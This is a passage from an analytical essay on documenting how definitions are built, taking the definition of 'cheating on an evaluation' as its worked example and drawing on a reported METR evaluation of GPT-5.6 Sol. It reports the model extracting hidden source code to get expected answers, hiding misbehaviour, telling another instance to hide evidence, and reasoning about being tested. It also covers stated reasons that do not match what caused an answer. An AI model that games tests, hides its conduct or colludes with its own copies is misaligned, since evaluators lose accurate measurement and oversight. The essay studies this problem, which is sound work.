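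Running a model a hundred times with the same prompt reveals little about whether a definition depends on its starting point, because every run starts from the same training text, fine-tuning and instructions. The runs show how often that model, with that prompt, gives each result. Rewording the prompt changes only the instructions, which are the smallest of these influences.

Using different models helps less than it seems to if they learned from much of the same text. Suppose n models each give a verdict on a case, and the verdicts of any two have a correlation of r. Their average is then only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent verdicts. With a hundred models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent verdicts, and adding more models would never raise it above two. The 0.5 is only an illustration. The real correlation would have to be measured and probably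 differs from topic to topic.

The same problem affects Drucker and Mahowald's suggestion that some concepts are harder to define than others. They suggest this because the Opus chains for a concept were about equally easy to attack. They may be right, but those chains also shared a model and an initial definition, which could explain the similarity. Drucker and Mahowald also mention that models may define "to lie", "to consent" and "to know" fairly well because philosophers have written so much about them. If several models agreed on a definition of knowledge, they might all be repeating the same literature.

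Betz and Richardson's 120 models come closer to having independent starting points, since each was trained on the texts of a different simulated group. Training that many was practical because the models were small and the language was artificial. For ordinary language models, the nearest equivalent would be to train several on separate collections of text and give them the same cases, which would take far more computation than repeating a prompt.

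## Does the process leave a record that others can check?

Few people who rely on a definition can test it by training several models on separate texts. They usually have only the definition and whatever record its author, a person or a language model, kept of how it was developed. An audit trail is a record complete enough for someone else to check the result.

A measurement from June 2026 gives a reason to want a record that others can check. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies the task disallows.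 In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

All three estimates use the same definition of cheating and differ only in how METR treated the runs that counted as cheating. But changing the definition could have just as large an effect. If it covered none of these runs, they would all count as successes, and the estimate would be over 270 hours. Anyone who relies on such an estimate therefore has reason to ask how the evaluators arrived at their definition.

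### What the record has to contain

To check a definition, a reader needs to know:

- what the definition is for, and how much its author cares about fit, simplicity and other theoretical virtues;
- the initial commitments, and how strongly the author held each one;
- the background theories and facts that the author used to apply principles to cases;
- every principle the author tried, including those she rejected;
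- each revision, with the claim it replaced and the reason for it;
- why the author stopped, and which conflicts remained.

Records like this are rare. In *Applying Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), Rechnitzer looked at earlier uses of the method and found none that was both explicit and comprehensive. She grants that Rawls may have applied it in *A Theory of Justice*, but readers cannot tell which judgments and principles he adjusted at each step, or why. She set out to provide a documented example.

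### A documented application

Rechnitzer studied the precautionary principle, which says roughly that people should act to prevent serious harm even if they are uncertain whether it will happen. She recorded her purpose, which was to justify a moral principle that can guide action. She then listed her initial commitments, which included general claims about precaution and verdicts on particular cases. One verdict is that a person who knows little about guns must not point one at someone and pull the trigger, even if she has examined it and thinks it isn't loaded.

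Rechnitzer gave each commitment a low, medium or high strength as a rough indication of its independent credibility. Two well-known versions of the precautionary principle got a low strength, partly because critics often cite them when attacking such principles as empty or paralysing.

To compare candidate principles, Rechnitzer scored how well each one fitted her current commitments. A candidate got 2 points for a commitment it implied, 1 for a commitment it partly implied, −0.5 if it implied neither the commitment nor its negation, and −2 if it contradicted the commitment. She multiplied these points by 1, 2 or 3 for commitments of low, medium or high strength, so a candidate lost 6 points for contradicting a high-strength commitment. She treated the totals as rough indicators, since low, medium and high are only a ranking and the multipliers assume equal gaps between them.

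For seven rounds she alternated between revising the principles and revising the commitments. One commitment that came up was that precautionary measures should not introduce serious threats of their own. This would rule out every measure when no option is completely safe, so she replaced it with the claim that a measure should not introduce a threat at least as severe as the one it is meant to prevent.

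She also kept track of commitments that she revised more than once. One was at first that a claimed link between a vaccine and autism is no reason to leave a child unvaccinated. In the third round she replaced this with the claim that the alleged link is not a plausible threat. In the sixth she went back to the original wording and replaced it with the claim that refusing the vaccine is not a proportional precaution. By returning to the original, as Beisbart and colleagues' model does, she kept small changes from adding up unnoticed.

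Rechnitzer stopped when the seventh round changed nothing. She claims to have reached only a preliminary reflective equilibrium, which depends on assumptions she did not defend, such as the existence of a suitable theory of rights.

### What proved hard to record

Nobody can list all their commitments at the start. In the fifth round, Rechnitzer adopted the commitment that people should not ignore information about possible outcomes just because it is too weak to give reliable probabilities. This conflicted with her principle at the time, which was to choose the action with the least bad worst case. She replaced that principle with a version of one she had rejected two rounds earlier. She says the process would probably have gone differently if she had stated such commitments at the beginning.

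Commitments are also hard to count. In one of her examples, the principle that lying is always wrong agrees with 25 commitments about ordinary lies and conflicts with one, which is that a person should lie to a would-be murderer about where the victim is. These numbers don't show that the 25 outweigh the one, because anyone could describe more cases of either kind. She advises comparing all candidates on the same list of commitments and continuing to look for commitments that might conflict with them.

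Some parts of the standard were too much work to apply at every step. Rechnitzer used support from background theories mainly to break ties and to assess the position at the end. She also found no general formula for trade-offs between the criteria, so she argued for each choice separately.

She set out to document everything, but she says the published process is to a significant degree a "cleaned up" reconstruction. She left out some confusing and misleading paths so that readers could follow the rest. The record still has value because it includes the reasons, and a reader can return to any step and find out where a different choice would lead.

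### A ledger for "cheating on an evaluation"

The following ledger is an invented example and does not describe what METR did. Suppose an evaluator is testing the ability to write working software, which includes choosing suitable tools. She wants to define cheating so that she can decide which successful runs are evidence of that ability. She wants the definition to fit her strong commitments and have as few conditions as possible.

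She writes down six initial commitments and then tries a rule-breaking definition, under which a model cheats on an evaluation if and only if it raises its score by a method the instructions forbid. The table also includes the bypassing definition, which she tries next. Under that definition, a model cheats if and only if it raises its score by a method that bypasses the ability she wants to test.

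| Case | What the model does | Initial verdict | Strength | Rule-breaking definition | Bypassing definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the expected answer from hidden source code, which the instructions do not mention | Cheating | High | Not cheating | Cheating |
| 2 | Submits code that exposes the hidden tests, which the instructions forbid, and writes a program that passes only those tests | Cheating | High | Cheating | Cheating |
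| 3 | Uses a public code library for routine work, which the instructions do not mention | Not cheating | High | Not cheating | Not cheating |
| 4 | Tries its program many times on practice examples that come with the task | Not cheating | Medium | Not cheating | Not cheating |
| 5 | Gets the answer from another model, although the instructions forbid outside help | Cheating | Medium | Cheating | Cheating |
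| 6 | Finds a published solution online, which the instructions do not mention, and submits it | Not cheating | Low | Not cheating | Cheating |

On Rechnitzer's scoring, a definition that fitted all six commitments would get 28 points. The rule-breaking definition gets 16, because it contradicts the evaluator's strong commitment about case 1. She could give up this commitment, but then a model that copied the answer would count as having shown it can write software. This would defeat her purpose, so she revises the definition instead.

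The bypassing definition gets 24 points. It accounts for case 1 but conflicts with her verdict on case 6, because a model that submits a published solution also bypasses the ability she is testing. This time she revises the commitment and accepts that the model cheated. She explains that she had been thinking about blame, and a model that breaks no instruction seems blameless. For her purpose, though, copying from a website is no better evidence of ability than copying from a hidden file. She gives the new verdict the same low strength as the old one. The definition now gets all 28 points, and she stops.

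### What a checker can recompute

A reader can check much of this without trusting the evaluator's story. She can see that the bypassing definition has only one condition, and she can apply it to each case to confirm that it agrees with the final verdicts. She can also compare the initial and final lists and see that five of the six verdicts survived and that the one that changed had the lowest strength. These checks would give the same results even if the evaluator had reached the definition another way or made up the story afterwards.

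The reader still has to use judgment. For example, she might doubt that the model in case 2 bypassed the ability to write software, since exposing hidden tests takes skill. The evaluator would answer that writing a program that works on new inputs takes a different skill. The reader can assess this answer, and the reasons for both revisions, because the ledger includes the purpose and the background.

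She can also try a definition that the ledger omits. METR's own definition suggests one with two parts. Under it, a model cheats if and only if it either uses a method that the instructions forbid or exploits a fault in the evaluation environment. Access to the hidden source code in case 1 is such a fault, but a published solution on an open website is not. The two-part definition therefore fits all six initial commitments and gets 28 points without revision.

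The two-part definition has an extra condition, but it is easier to apply because nobody has to decide which ability each task is supposed to test. The evaluator may still prefer the bypassing definition, since the two-part one would let a model with a good search engine look like a good programmer. But she now has to argue for this preference, whereas in the original ledger her definition seemed to have no serious competitor. An author should therefore report the best rival end points she knows of. Rechnitzer asks for real alternatives, including widely endorsed ones that the author rejects. Readers can't check how hard the author looked for rivals, but they can add their own, as in this example.

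The final estimates alone do not show how much the choice of definition matters. To find out what METR's figures would be under another definition, a reader would have to reclassify the runs. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

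### Choosing the commitments afterwards

Readers cannot recompute the list of initial commitments, so they have to take the evaluator's word that these were the evaluator's verdicts before there was a definition to defend. An evaluator who wants the rule-breaking definition to win, perhaps because it would give a model a longer time horizon, can leave out case 1. Every calculation in the ledger would still be correct, but the rule-breaking definition would fit all five remaining commitments, get the maximum of 22 points and require no revisions.

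A suitable list would rarely be hard to find. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, every full equilibrium state has a starting list that can lead to it. Outside the model, an author can make one just by selecting cases. Suppose a definition agrees with 70% of her verdicts. If she picked six cases at random from a large number, the chance that the definition fits all six would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If she picks the cases after writing the definition, she can make sure it fits all six. So a perfect fit on six cases is some evidence for a definition if the list came first, but almost none if the author chose the list to suit it.

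She can also raise the score by adding cases. The rule-breaking definition gets 16 of 28 points in the original ledger, or 57%. Ten more cases like case 3, each about a different code library, would raise this to 76 of 88, or 86%, but the conflict about case 1 would be just as serious. So a reader should look at the individual conflicts as well as the total.

Strengths are just as easy to adjust. In the ledger, the evaluator gives the verdict on case 6 a low strength and later gives the verdict up. If she had rated it high, the rule-breaking and bypassing definitions would have tied on fit, at 20 of 32 points, before she revised any commitment. A reader cannot tell whether she was unsure of this verdict from the start or rated it low because it conflicted with the definition she preferred.

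A person who has worked on a definition for months may sincerely but wrongly remember having always held the commitments that support it.

### Protecting the list

As a precaution, the author can write down her purpose, her commitments, how strongly she holds each one, and her priorities, and give a copy to someone else before she proposes a definition. She then can't drop an awkward case without leaving a trace. But a dated list proves only that she wrote it before she published the definition. She may already have had the definition in mind, or she may have prepared several lists and shown only the one that worked. This is easy with a language model, because she can run the whole process a hundred times and keep the best run. To prevent this, she would have to commit in advance to reporting every run.

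A fixed list can also be too rigid. If Rechnitzer had allowed no additions after the start, she would have had to ignore the commitment that overturned her principle in the fifth round. A better rule would allow additions but require the author to date them, say what prompted them, and test every candidate against them, including rejected ones. Otherwise an author could choose to add only the cases that count against a rival candidate.

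Another precaution is to get the commitments from other people. Rechnitzer recommends consulting practitioners and people whom the principle would affect, although her own study used only her own commitments. For a definition of cheating, one could ask evaluators, software engineers and the companies that develop the models. The author then can't adjust the verdicts to fit her definition, but she still decides whom to ask, which cases to describe and how to word them. Some of the people she asks will also have an interest in the answer. For example, a company whose models often exploit the test environment would benefit from a narrow definition.

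Whoever collects the verdicts should do so before people discuss them. Brun, Betz and Beisbart describe a simulation by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which agents told one another their verdicts, and groups that communicated more were more likely to converge on the same principle. Agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who answered separately.

If people disagree about a case, the author has to decide whether to keep it. Tersman would drop judgments that equally competent people reject. In the ledger, people would probably disagree most about case 6. Without it, the bypassing definition and the two-part definition both get the full 26 points. Dropping it makes the list less open to objection but removes the only commitment on which the two definitions differ.

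A reader can also ask for verdicts on cases the author didn't use. If the definition was built around conveniently chosen cases, it will probably do worse on these. A human author who knows the definition may give verdicts that suit it, even without meaning to. With a language model, the reader can ask in a new conversation that leaves out the definition, although the verdicts may still depend on how the question is worded.

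### Starting again from a different list

The reader can test how much the result depends on each commitment by changing one at a time and repeating the process. Dropping or reversing each of the evaluator's six commitments gives 12 such changes. The results below assume that she scores the definitions before revising any other commitment. The bypassing definition stays ahead of the rule-breaking one unless the change drops or reverses the verdict on case 1, which puts it behind. The two-part definition leads the bypassing one by 4 points unless the change concerns the verdict on case 6. Dropping that verdict produces a tie, and reversing it puts the bypassing definition ahead by 4.

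This is more useful than the total score because it shows which disagreements would matter. Someone who rejects the rule-breaking definition has to defend the verdict on case 1, which most people will probably accept. Someone who prefers the bypassing definition to the two-part one has to defend a changed verdict on case 6, or argue that simplicity matters more than fit. Arguing about the code library in case 3 would not help with either choice.

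The number of tests grows quickly if commitments might matter in combination. A list of 50 commitments allows 100 single changes but 4,900 pairs of changes. It may be enough to test the weakest commitments and those that decided between the leading candidates. A more serious limit is that these tests vary only the commitments on the list, so they would not reveal that someone had left out case 1. A reader can discover the omission only by thinking of the case herself or by asking people who did not help write the ledger.

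If a language model carries out the process, telling it to assume a different commitment may not change its judgments much. The model can write "I accept that using a published solution is cheating" at the top of its ledger and still judge later cases by what it learned in training. The test is therefore more informative if the reader also checks whether the model's verdicts on similar cases changed.

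### When a language model gives the reasons

A language model can leave a fuller record than Rechnitzer did, because the person running it can save every prompt and answer, including the failed attempts that a human author would omit. But even a complete record doesn't show what caused the model to write its answers. Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that the reasons a model states may not be what caused its answer. For example, a model may change its answer because of a hint in the question and then give an explanation that doesn't mention the hint.

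For some purposes, it does not matter whether a model's stated reason actually caused its verdict. If a model reverses its verdict on case 6 on the stated grounds that copying is no evidence of programming ability, a reader can judge that reason on its merits without knowing what caused the reversal. Rechnitzer, like Baumberger and Brun, does not require human authors to report how they actually came to their views.

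The real cause of a model's choices matters when the reader depends on those choices and cannot check them. Suppose training has given a model a tendency to favour definitions that permit its usual methods. It may then leave out cases like case 1, dismiss awkward verdicts as weak, and stop looking for rival definitions once it has one that permits those methods. Each reason in its ledger could still be good. The tendency would also affect how the model applied the definition to new cases, so a reader who relied on the stated reasons would predict its verdicts badly.

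METR's report gives grounds for caution about the reasons a model states, though METR did not study how often they are misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to hide evidence. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because such training could push a model to hide its intentions there. METR also thinks better behaviour in a later model could be a bad sign if the model had merely learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a tidier ledger may not come from a more careful process.

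A reader can test a stated reason by changing the circumstances it mentions. The model in the example says it reversed its verdict on case 6 because the purpose is to measure programming ability. The reader can run the process again with a different purpose, such as measuring how well a model finds information online. Submitting a published solution would then be a good way to show that ability, so the stated reason would no longer apply. If the model still reverses its verdict, something else was probably responsible. If it keeps its original verdict, the stated reason has passed one test, though the model may only have worked out what answer the new purpose called for. This is realistic, because METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about its evaluation environment.
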